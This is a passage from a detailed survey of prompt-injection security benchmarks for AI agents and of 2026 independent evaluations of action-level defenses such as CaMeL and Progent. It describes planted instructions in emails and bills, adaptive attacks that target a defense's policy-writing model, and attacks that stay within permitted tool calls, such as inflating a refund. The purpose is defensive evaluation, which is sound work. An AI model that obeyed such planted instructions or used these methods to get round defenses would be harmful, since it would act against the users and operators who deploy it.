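Random variation accounts for some of the smaller differences. Two of the MCPTox versions were identical, yet the attack success rate against GPT-5-mini differed by about two points between them. AgentDojo's half-point change is well within that range. Benign utility on AgentDojo fell by 5.4 points in tasks that needed the renamed tool but rose by 5.2 points in tasks that did not, so the researchers treat the fall as only suggestive.

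The renaming in Agent Security Bench may also have changed the tools' apparent purpose as well as their tone. "DNSConfiguration" sounds like a tool with a legitimate use, so an agent could reasonably call it more often. The researchers tried to create neutral names that described the same functions, but only 10 of 32 passed a blind check, and they dropped that part of the experiment.

For a security test, this ambiguity may not matter much, because an attacker who supplies a malicious tool also chooses its name and has no reason to call it "DNSPoisoning". Karamchandani and colleagues point out that results with the original names then understate what an attacker can achieve, by 12 to 13 points on the two models. The forced insertion that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found instead makes agents look more vulnerable than they are. Because the sizes of the two errors differ between models, they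 do not cancel out, and no fixed adjustment can correct an old score from this benchmark.

The researchers recommend that anyone making a general claim about security test at least one renamed version and report how much the score changes. They did not test whether renaming changes the ranking of models or defenses, which would matter more to most readers than the absolute scores.

### The cost of a separate corrected version

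Bhagwatkar and colleagues published corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, but they recommend only the first, AgentDojo-Revised, for future evaluations. Their project page does not mention whether the benchmarks' authors replied, merged the changes or disputed them. Users received most of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's earlier fixes through AgentDojo itself, but they have to seek out AgentDojo-Revised to get the newer corrections.

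The two audits from October 2026 appeared a year after the corrected versions, but neither used them. Yin ran the official AgentDojo. Karamchandani and colleagues ran the original versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench and do not cite the 2025 audit. Their experiment therefore does not show how much a tool's name matters when the benchmark no longer forces the tool on the agent. Even these researchers, who were looking for faults in the benchmarks, had not switched to the revised versions, but two papers are too few to estimate how many others have.

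Developers have understandable reasons to stay with the original. Most published scores come from it, and a developer who switches has to rerun every earlier defense for comparison. Competitors may also hesitate to use a version that the developers of another defense maintain. Those who prefer AgentDojo's definition of utility under attack would want the repaired bill but not necessarily the new Slack checkers.

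The next table shows why it is risky to mix the versions. It gives utility under attack for GPT-4o, from the auditors' own runs.

| Defense | Original AgentDojo | AgentDojo-Revised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 66.23% | 75.20% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 69.91% | 79.86% |
| Protect AI's detector | 32.02% | 39.65% |
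| Sanitizer | 67.99% | 72.59% |

The Sanitizer seems to raise an agent's utility under attack by 7.1 points over no defense on the original benchmark, but by only 0.4 points on the revised one, far less than the variation between runs. Comparing spotlighting's original score with the undefended agent's revised score would wrongly suggest that spotlighting reduces utility by 6 points, although it raises utility in both versions of the benchmark.

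AgentDojo could avoid much of this confusion by adding the uncontroversial repairs under a new version number and keeping the old version available, as it did for earlier changes. It could report the disputed part as two scores, one for completing the user's task and another for completing it without side effects. Until then, a developer can run both versions, since a second run takes little work compared with building a defense.

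## Who checks submitted tasks and scores: shared libraries and leaderboards

Testers can run AgentDojo from its original code or from a port (a rewritten version) in Inspect Evals, a shared library of evaluations for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. The library's maintainers decide whether a port is faithful to the original, who may correct it and which scores to publish with it. Many testers depend on these decisions. According to Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a funding proposal from autumn 2025, the library's users include the UK institute, CAISI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

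The UK AI Security Institute started the library with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In the launch announcement, the UK institute complained that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the results without peer review.

### What a port had to show

Until May 2026, outsiders could submit the code for a new port directly to Inspect Evals. Maintainers wanted benchmarks from established groups, with published results for at least one frontier model so that they had something to compare the port with. Under the library's *Technical Contribution Guide*, evaluations that were designed by individuals and haven't been published or used elsewhere are still generally not acceptable.

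Volunteers wrote many of the ports, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). They worked in groups of five to ten engineers, each of which had one manager and ran for five weeks. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the scoring and how to verify it, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. Volunteers then tested each other's ports on part of the data, and reviewers read the logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks.

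A ported benchmark's scores had to be within 5% of the reference results. Larger differences were fairly common, because benchmark authors often don't publish exact settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset where feasible, but many used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the data.

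Samples that small can't reliably show whether a port meets a 5% rule. Suppose the published attack success rate is 30%, and a contributor tests 95 cases, a tenth of the current AgentDojo. A perfectly faithful port would miss the published rate by more than five percentage points about 29% of the time, from sampling error alone. A faulty port with a true rate of 40% would score within five points of the published rate about 16% of the time.

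The rule also tests only whether a port is faithful, and a faithful port reproduces the original's errors. If a volunteer had fixed AgentDojo's unpayable bill, the port's utility score would have moved away from the published one. Contributors could still make such changes if they documented them. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* calls for a table comparing the port's scores with the published ones, a summary of any changes to the original method, and a note on whether the test data may have entered models' training data.

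By April 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* also required evidence that a benchmark was valid: a report on whether the tasks and scoring measured what the benchmark was named for, and an analysis of each tested model's runs. Maintainers recommended using coding agents to prepare these documents, and a human maintainer reviewed the code before merging it.

Contributors of new tasks to lm-evaluation-harness, another shared library, are asked to compare their results on a publicly available model with published results. Outsiders can repeat this comparison even after companies withdraw their old models, which is an advantage over testing on a commercial frontier model.

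### The register

By May 2026, the library had grown to over 120 evaluations, and its maintainers could no longer keep them all working in one package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. Evaluations need stable versions of other software, but different evaluations need different versions. Thorough quality checks also took so long that they discouraged submissions.

On 8 May, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one exact version of it. Older ports, including AgentDojo's, stay in the library.

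A program checks that the repository is public, the version exists and no other evaluation has the same name. Anthropic's language model Claude then reads the code to check that the tasks exist, that each has a dataset and a way of scoring, that the description is accurate and that the code contains nothing malicious. A maintainer can overrule Claude but not the program. Claude reads text that the submitter controls, so it could be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection here too, though a human reviewer also handles each submission.

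Neither check establishes that the scores are correct. Submitters report their own results, which may come from an older version of the code than the one listed. If they later change only the results, Claude does not review the entry again. Inspect Evals no longer requires evaluations to follow its validity and scoring guidelines for acceptance, and instead plans to show users how well each one follows them.

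The register makes it easy to identify exactly which code produced a score, but a repair reaches users only when someone updates the entry. The register would also suit AgentDojo-Revised, the corrected version from the 2025 audit. Its developers could list it without settling the dispute over its definition of utility, though users would then have to decide which version to trust.

The rules for correcting older ports also changed. In May 2026, the maintainers welcomed fixes from anyone who opened an issue, added tests, tried the evaluation on a few samples and raised its version number if scores might change. A language model reviewed each fix first, and a person usually followed within a couple of days. By 25 September, only contributors approved in advance could submit code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Everyone else can report a fault and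 upload logs that demonstrate it, but must wait for an approved contributor to fix it.

By then the library also had a new maintainer, the London nonprofit Generality Labs. Arcadia Impact had managed it under contract to the UK institute since January 2025.

### The AgentDojo and AgentHarm ports

The AgentDojo port is more useful for testing models than for testing defenses. It leaves out the original's example defenses and includes only one ready-made attack, so users have to add any defense or adaptive attack they want to test. It also offers only version 1.2.1 of the tasks, so users cannot rerun an older version to see whether a correction changed a score.

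The 5% rule was applied loosely to this port. The *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals compares six scores with the original leaderboard, and three differ by more than five percentage points, including GPT-4o's attack success rate. The maintainers could have run the original cases alone to check whether the newer injection tasks explain the gap in attack success rate. Users still can, since the port lets them select injection tasks by number.

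Those test runs date from June 2025. The port's change history has only one entry, from February 2026, which records a new numbering scheme that makes the port version 2-A. A full citation of a score from the port therefore needs both that version number and AgentDojo's, 1.2.1.

AgentHarm needed less rewriting because its developers, from Gray Swan and the UK institute, had built it in Inspect. However, its inclusion is weaker evidence of outside review, since the UK institute also funded the library.

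People also seem to be using fewer AgentHarm tasks than the original paper describes. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a public test set of 264 tasks, with four variants of each of 66 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which adapts AgentHarm to another testing system, counts 176 cases from 44 scenarios in eight categories.

The categories missing from the 176 cases are probably self-harm, terrorism and violence. Andriushchenko and colleagues left these out when they compared agents with chatbots, and every refusal rate in that comparison corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 44. If the 176 cases are the same subset, a new score on them is not comparable with the paper's main results, which cover all 264.

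### What leaderboards verify

BrowserGym's leaderboard ranks agents by how well they carry out tasks on websites. It covers capability, not safety, but its entry form addresses problems that also affect safety scores. Submitters give a standard error and state whether they followed the evaluation protocol, whether they tuned the agent to the benchmark, and whether others can reproduce the result. Someone who reruns an existing agent can add a second score marked "Reproduced" next to the original.

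The submitter provides all of these answers, and the rules do not require logs. The form also has no field for who carried out a reproduction, so the label alone does not show whether it was independent.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, instead restricts how people run the test. For the original leaderboard, Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* requires version 0.1.1 of the dataset and the default time limits, and submitters contact the maintainers to have their results added. Requiring a single version prevents the confusion over case counts that affects AgentDojo. The time limits matter because an agent given twice as long may solve more tasks without being any better. The published instructions don't explain how the maintainers check that submitters followed either rule.

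Neither set of rules requires the maintainers to rerun the agent, whereas RobustBench's maintainers rerun image classifiers. It is unclear whether the maintainers of any agent safety leaderboard rerun submitted defenses. To do so, they would need each defense's code, access to the model it protects and a budget for every submission. They would also have to choose an attack, and developers could soon tune their defenses to a fixed one.

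### Public tasks and held-out tasks

Developers can tune against public tasks too, deliberately or because the tasks end up in a model's training data. To guard against this, AgentHarm's developers divided their 440 tasks into three sets. They published 10% for adjusting attacks and defenses and 60% for the final test, and kept 30% private. They have never sent the private tasks through a public model service, where the provider could record them. Instead, they run copies of models in their own cloud account.

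The published files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI companies find the files and remove them from training data. It works only if companies look for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that memorising the public tasks would not help much, because the grading depends on a series of correct actions. That is true for a model trying to complete the tasks, but a model could look safe by learning only to recognise and refuse those particular requests.

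The private set can expose a model that was trained on the public set, if testers know how scores on the two sets differed before any such training. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested seven models on both sets around the time of release. The table shows results for three of them when no attack was used. The harm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed.

| Model | Harm score, public | Harm score, private | Refusals, public | Refusals, private |
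|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 12.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% |

Across all seven models, the harm score averaged only 1.4 points higher on the private tasks, so a gap between 5% on the public tasks and 25% on the private ones would be suspicious in a later model. Smaller gaps would be hard to interpret because the private set contains only 33 basic tasks. If task scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, and the four variants of each task gave similar results, the standard error of the difference between the two sets' average scores would be about 8.5 points.

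Keeping tasks private makes it harder for outsiders to explain differences in scores. All four Claude models in the comparison refused less often on the private tasks than on the public ones, Claude 3 Opus by 18.5 points and the other three by about 12. Training on the public tasks can't explain this, since these models came out before the benchmark did. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, its average harm score was 91% on the public tasks and 37% on the private ones. The private tasks may be harder, their grading code may miss some successes, or the language model that detects refusals may have missed some refusals. If the tasks were public, an outsider could read the logs to find out why the scores differ.

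Private tasks are also hard to use in a shared library. Abbas and colleagues report that benchmark developers restrict access in different ways, which makes it hard for the library to obtain results. They propose a centralised, trusted protocol for maintaining private test sets and giving testers access to them.

Jay, the library's head of technology and standards, suggests that people deciding whether to publish an evaluation ask themselves whether they would mind AI companies training on it. Training on AgentHarm would be welcome if it made models refuse harmful requests in general, but a model that learned to refuse only the published requests could get the same public score.

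### The cost of checking

Rerunning a static test is cheap. In 2024, AgentHarm's public test cost $1 to $4 to run on GPT-4o, plus at most $0.50 for grading, and AgentDojo's 629 cases cost about $35.

Adaptive tests are far more expensive. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses, their search allowed 800 attempts on each of 80 cases, or 64,000 in all. At AgentDojo's 2024 price of about 5.6 cents per case, that would cost up to $3,600 per defense, not counting the model that writes the attacks. The search stops when it succeeds, so the best defenses cost the most to test. Testing every entry on a 50-entry leaderboard once would cost up to $180,000.

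Testers can save money by not repeating runs unnecessarily. Abbas and colleagues recommend running 100 randomly chosen items ten times each, then choosing a number of repeats, *K*, for which

E[σᵢ²] / *K* ≪ Var(*x̄*)

The left side is the average variance between repeated runs of the same item, divided by the number of repeats. The right side is the variance between the items' average scores. If the two variances are 0.04 and 0.20, the standard error of the overall score on 100 items is 4.9 points after one run of each item and 4.6 after four. Running 400 different items once each, for the same money, would reduce it to 2.4.

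The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that automates part of this decision. According to the institute, it keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Both methods suit an average score, but testers also repeat attempts to learn whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, as in CAISI's experiment with 25 attempts.

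Staff time is harder to fund than computing. Arcadia Impact valued its work on the library up to autumn 2025 at about £110,000, or roughly £1,200 for each of the library's 90 or so evaluations at the time. It had asked the UK institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for 1.2. It expected to have less than two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions within its target times. Individual grantmakers then provided $50,000 to cover the gap, and one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions.

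Funding proposals tend to emphasise need, but this one also includes complaints about the applicant's own product. Staff at the UK institute and CAISI did not fully trust the library's ports, so they ran their own checks, duplicating work the library was meant to save. The problems they reported included badly configured tools and undetected cheating by models. Errors in the library can also spread to versions based on it. A UK institute researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact said that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on the library's copy.

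Arcadia Impact attributes many of the problems to weak incentives. Researchers write benchmarks for papers, not for high-stakes tests before a model's release, and have too little reason to do slow quality checks. Some computer science conferences offer a partial remedy called artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check that an accepted paper's code is available and runs, and sometimes that it reproduces the main results. But this usually happens once, around publication, and many of AgentDojo's faults were found only months or years later.

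### What item-level results let others recompute

Outsiders can do some of this checking without paying for new runs if they have the result for every test case. They can then compare two defenses case by case, as Abbas and colleagues recommend for models. Suppose defense A fails in 100 of 1,000 cases and defense B in 80. Based on the totals alone, the difference is 2 percentage points, plus or minus 2.5, which could be chance. If B's 80 failures are all among A's 100, the margin of error shrinks to 0.9 points, and B is clearly better on these cases.

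Outsiders can use the gaps in the AgentDojo table published by Stanford's AIMS Lab to infer which agents were probably tested on items added after the original release. The table has 29 combinations of model and defense and 1,081 items, and 74% of its cells are filled. The original release had 753 items, counting injection tasks run on their own. If 25 combinations covered only those items and four covered all 1,081, 73.8% of the cells would be filled. No other division between the two sets rounds to 74%. The four are probably Llama 3.3 70B and Meta-SecAlign, each with and without a repeated user request, because the sample answers for a later data-theft task include only those kinds of agent.

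The lab therefore seems to have ranked these four on a different set of tasks from the rest. Anyone with the full data could correct this by averaging scores over only the 753 shared items.

More seriously, the page labels each result "correct" or "incorrect" without defining "correct" for cases with an attack. GPT-4o with AgentDojo's tool filter averages 35%. The published results for this defense, 56% utility under attack and 7.5% attack success, show what its average over the 753 original items should be under four possible definitions of "correct".

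| Meaning of "correct" when there is an attack | Expected average |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the user's task | At least 47% |
| The attack failed | At least 77% |
| The agent solved the user's task and the attack failed | At least 40% |
| The attack succeeded | At most 23% |

None of these definitions fits. The data may combine utility and security results, or results from several attacks, or the row may cover a different set of items. Until someone finds out, the averages can't support a claim that one defense is safer than another. An outsider could compare the labels with what the agents did, because the sample answers include the start of each agent's conversation and AgentDojo released the full conversations from its original experiments.

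## Independent tests of action-level defenses, 2026

Most of the defenses that outsiders had broken by the end of 2025 were model-level. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested included no action-level ones, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published scores of the best-known action-level defense, CaMeL. In 2026, several groups tested CaMeL and a second action-level defense, Progent, with longer tasks, new attackers and new kinds of attack. Attacks mostly succeeded less often than they had against detectors, but the defended agents often did much less of the user's work. None of these tests was as strong as the one Nasr and colleagues used to break their twelve defenses.

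### How CaMeL handles a payment

Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and eight others presented CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It follows what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the Dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: read the file, extract the payee's account and the amount, then send the money.
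2. An interpreter runs the program. It opens the file and passes the text to the second model, which extracts the account and the amount but cannot call any tools.
3. The interpreter labels both values with where they came from and who may see them.
4. Before it makes the payment, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy written for the banking tools.

If the bill contains an instruction to email the user's data to a stranger, the instruction has no effect because the program has no line that sends email. If the attacker has changed the account number on the bill, the number reaches the payment call, and only the policy can stop the payment. A policy could require the payee's account to come from a trusted source and otherwise ask the user to approve the payment, but it would also interrupt the payment of a legitimate bill.

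Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarize what CaMeL's developers claim. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded, but the threat model excludes attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, for example by making a summary misleading. The developers also demonstrated two side channels, ways for private data to leak without passing through a forbidden call. In one, the attacker tries to trigger an error in the program, and whether the error occurs reveals something about the data.

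### How Progent handles a hijacked email

Progent checks each tool call before it runs and leaves the agent itself unchanged. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who asks the agent to do whatever tasks are listed in a to-do email from Alice.

A language model first reads the request and the list of tools, and writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The model therefore proposes to allow three more tools, to read emails, look up the Slack account and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account, the model narrows the posting rule to that account.

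The agent then reads the recent emails. One contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the agent follows it by calling the tool that sends email. No Progent rule allows this call, so Progent blocks it and returns an error. The agent then continues and posts the summary.

Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the values passed to it. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. This part is ordinary code, but a model writes and updates the rules, and after the first policy it does so after reading untrusted data. Shi and colleagues therefore check each update with a solver, a program that can compare two sets of logical conditions for every possible input. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

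*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A policy update that keeps or reduces the set of allowed calls doesn't need approval. An update that allows any new call needs the user's approval, even if it removes others. If the planted instruction had caused the policy-writing model to allow outgoing email, the solver would have flagged the change, and the user could have refused it.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved utility on two benchmarks while making attacks much less successful. On AgentDojo, attack success was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it, and on Agent Security Bench the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. They simulated a careless user who approves every request, so the solver's check could not prevent any attack, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced attack success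 to 2.5%. A more careful user should be safer, and would have needed to review only 6% of updates.

They also state that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text output and cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the user's task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. It does not mention the solver's check, which addresses the loosening problem as long as somebody refuses bad requests.

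### Why rules may be harder to beat than detectors

To get past a detector, an attacker has to find a wording that the detector accepts and the agent follows, and there are endless wordings to try. Rewording does not help against a rule that forbids outgoing email, because the call still goes to the same tool. The attacker then has to achieve the goal with calls that the rules allow, or get the rules changed.

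Narisetty and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The database could then no longer run the user's text as a command. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data and ordinary language does not. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust and which actions a vague request permits, and in Progent a language model makes the second decision.

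An adaptive attack on an action-level defense would therefore differ from the attacks that broke the detectors. It might target the model that writes the policy or the user who approves exceptions, or it might use only permitted calls.

### A small reproduction of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, tried the first approach in June 2026. Progent's developers had already attacked its policy-writing model in tests with GPT-4o, and attack success had stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The LaunchSafe team asked whether Progent would remain effective with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, run on a single graphics processor.

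The study used the first eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace suites, each paired with every injection task in its suite. It left out the travel suite because the small model got stuck in long loops. It tested three conditions: no defense with AgentDojo's standard attack, Progent with the same attack, and Progent with an attack written for the study to persuade the policy-writing model that the malicious action was legitimate. The whole experiment was run three times.

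| Suite | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

(The utility figures are for the standard attack. Under the adaptive attack, mean utility with Progent was 25.8%.)

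The study confirms that Progent can block many standard attacks even when a weak model writes the rules. The clearest evidence is from Banking, where attack success fell tenfold and the agent did as much of the user's work as before. In Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with Progent, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent could no longer do much. Progent also reduced attack success less than its developers had reported, sixfold instead of fortyfold.

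Workspace contributes nothing to the comparison because no attack succeeded there even without a defense. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the planted text had reached the agent. In the run they describe, the agent read the text, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding workspace, the mean attack success rate would be 38.7% with no defense, 6.3% with Progent and 3.9% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

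The adaptive result is the weakest part of the study. In 216 banking runs, the standard attack succeeded 4 times and the adaptive attack 8 times. In 120 Slack runs, the standard attack succeeded 13 times and the adaptive attack 5 times. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive text was milder and so less likely to make the agent obey, but they did not test this by running it against the undefended agent. If the adaptive attack had succeeded 4% of the time without any defense, Progent would not be the reason for its low success rate.

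Their attack was also a single handwritten template, which they did not refine after seeing the results. They conclude that Progent's deterministic gate held, but the gate allows whatever the current rules permit, and their setup let updates loosen the rules as well as tighten them. The result therefore depends on how the policy-writing model behaved. For that role, they replaced the developers' GPT-4o with the same small Qwen model that ran the agent. A stronger model might be harder to fool or might break fewer legitimate tasks.

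Across the three runs, the mean attack success rate with Progent had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The pipeline therefore gives stable results on these 24 user tasks, but repeating them does not show how it would do on others. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

LaunchSafe builds its products on action-level enforcement, so it benefits from a favourable result. Its researchers state most of these weaknesses and describe the work as preliminary and not peer reviewed. They do not claim to have shown that such defenses are robust.

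### Longer tasks in AgentDyn

In *AgentDyn* (February 2026), Li, Wen and colleagues examined whether agents with these defenses can still do realistic work. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For the rest, a defense can fix the plan at the start and lose little. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defense can ignore all outside instructions without much loss.

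AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 security cases involving shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. Each task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page that the user must log in first. The tasks average 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues also restricted attackers to places they could plausibly control, such as an advertising banner on somebody else's website rather than the site's main text.

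The table gives their results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's standard attack. DRIFT, the rule-based defense mentioned earlier, plans tool calls in advance and uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results.

| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
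| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent did not complete a single task either, so the result is no better than that of a defense that blocks every call. Li and colleagues explain that CaMeL writes its program before it reads any data, so it cannot add a step that becomes necessary later. A lack of suitable policies may be a second reason. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, and Li and colleagues report using the official code but do not describe writing new policies. Another team decided not to test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed so many.

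They also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. This instruction makes automatic scoring possible but removes the user approval that CaMeL and Progent are designed to fall back on. Some tasks might have succeeded if a person had answered a few questions.

According to Li and colleagues, Progent failed because its model could not assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. Results varied with the model, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, benign utility with Progent was 25%, about half the undefended figure. DRIFT gives the most informative security result of the three, because it stopped 98% of the attacks that succeeded without it while the agent still completed more than half as many tasks as it did undefended.

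Three of the six researchers behind AgentDyn had also helped develop DRIFT, so DRIFT's comparatively good result needs an outside check. But the team also reported unfavorable results for its members' own work. DRIFT lost a large share of its utility, and PIGuard, a detector the same three had co-written, left GPT-4o with 10% benign utility. The team's attack was static, and they consider it weak against the latest models, so AgentDyn mainly tests usefulness.

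### Attacks adapted to each defense in AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) added an automatic attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A language model receives the success rates of earlier attack texts, proposes reasons why some failed and writes a new one. By default it gets six rounds for each target. It is not told which defense is running or shown the agent's output. The same text has to work for every user request that might lead the agent to read it, whereas Nasr and colleagues could tailor each text to a single request.

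The AgentDojo tests used 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel suites. They omitted the workspace suite because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The table covers GPT-4o-mini and leaves out three of the ten defenses: a reminder, spotlighting and PromptGuard. Even the static attack succeeded at least 39% of the time against these three.

| Defense | Static attack | AutoDojo, all tasks | AutoDojo, action-open tasks | Benign utility |
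|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| DataFilter (a model that removes injections) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 54.2% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

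Attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against each of the four action-level defenses, on all five models tested. PIGuard had stopped every static attack, but 28% of AutoDojo's attacks got past it and hijacked the agent.

Ma and colleagues call a user task action-open if it leaves the choice of action entirely to outside content, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. A param-open task names the action but leaves a detail such as the amount or the recipient to outside content, as in a request to pay a bill. A fully specified task leaves nothing open. With PIGuard as the defense, the attack success rate was 54.2% on action-open tasks, 31.1% on param-open tasks and 17.3% on fully specified tasks. When the user delegates the decision, an attacker's text can pass for ordinary task data, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect.

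The action-open figures rest on only four user tasks and 24 security cases. PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 of the 24, and even if the cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 72%. Progent also did worse on these tasks with another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases. The low rates elsewhere may come with reduced utility. Ma and colleagues explain that on such tasks Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data, which stops the attacker but may also stop the user's own job. They do not report benign utility separately for the three kinds of task.

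Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with its developers' own code and policies and found that benign utility fell by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. The published loss with o3 was 7 points, so the loss evidently depends heavily on which model writes the programs. On AgentDyn's tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, and AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded 12.7% of the time.

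ROPE seems to offer the best balance in these results. It blocks a sensitive call if a key value comes from untrusted content instead of the user. But Ma also led ROPE's development, and three other members of the AutoDojo team contributed, so outsiders would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

Two design choices probably made the action-level defenses look stronger than they are. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against Progent and DRIFT with one model writing the policies and plans, then measured success with another, GPT-4o. The attacks were therefore tuned to a slightly different system from the one they faced. AutoDojo also must return a new text even if an existing one works better, which is how it could score below the static attack against Progent. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the researchers describe their results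 as lower bounds.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

The attacks in AgentDojo usually ask for something the user did not want done. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks that instead alter the outcome of the task in progress. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged purchase. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the marketplace's order record, which authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. The agent has to call the refund tool either way, so a rule about which tools it may call cannot distinguish the attack from the legitimate refund.

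The researchers built 90 such cases at Amazon and ran them on five models. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time.

| Defense | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| DRIFT, removal of suspicious text only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly helped. In a closer look at two models, it blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted. This confirms a limit that Shi and colleagues had stated, so it does not refute their claim. It does show how much that limit matters for an agent that handles refunds or invoices.

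DRIFT's rules added nothing here. The protection came from the language model that removes suspicious text, which is a model-level defense. The same component may partly explain DRIFT's good results on AgentDyn, so those results are weak evidence that rules outside the model resist attack.

Most of CaMeL's drop in attack success, from 17.0% to 1.3%, could come from failed tasks. In these cases the harm usually comes from an action that the user's task requires, so an agent that fails before taking that action cannot cause the harm. Benign utility fell from 95.3% to 13.3%, and a proportional fall in attack success would have brought it to about 2.4% (17.0% × 13.3/95.3). Zhang and colleagues also wrote CaMeL's policies for these environments themselves, and different policies might let the agent complete more tasks or let more attacks succeed.

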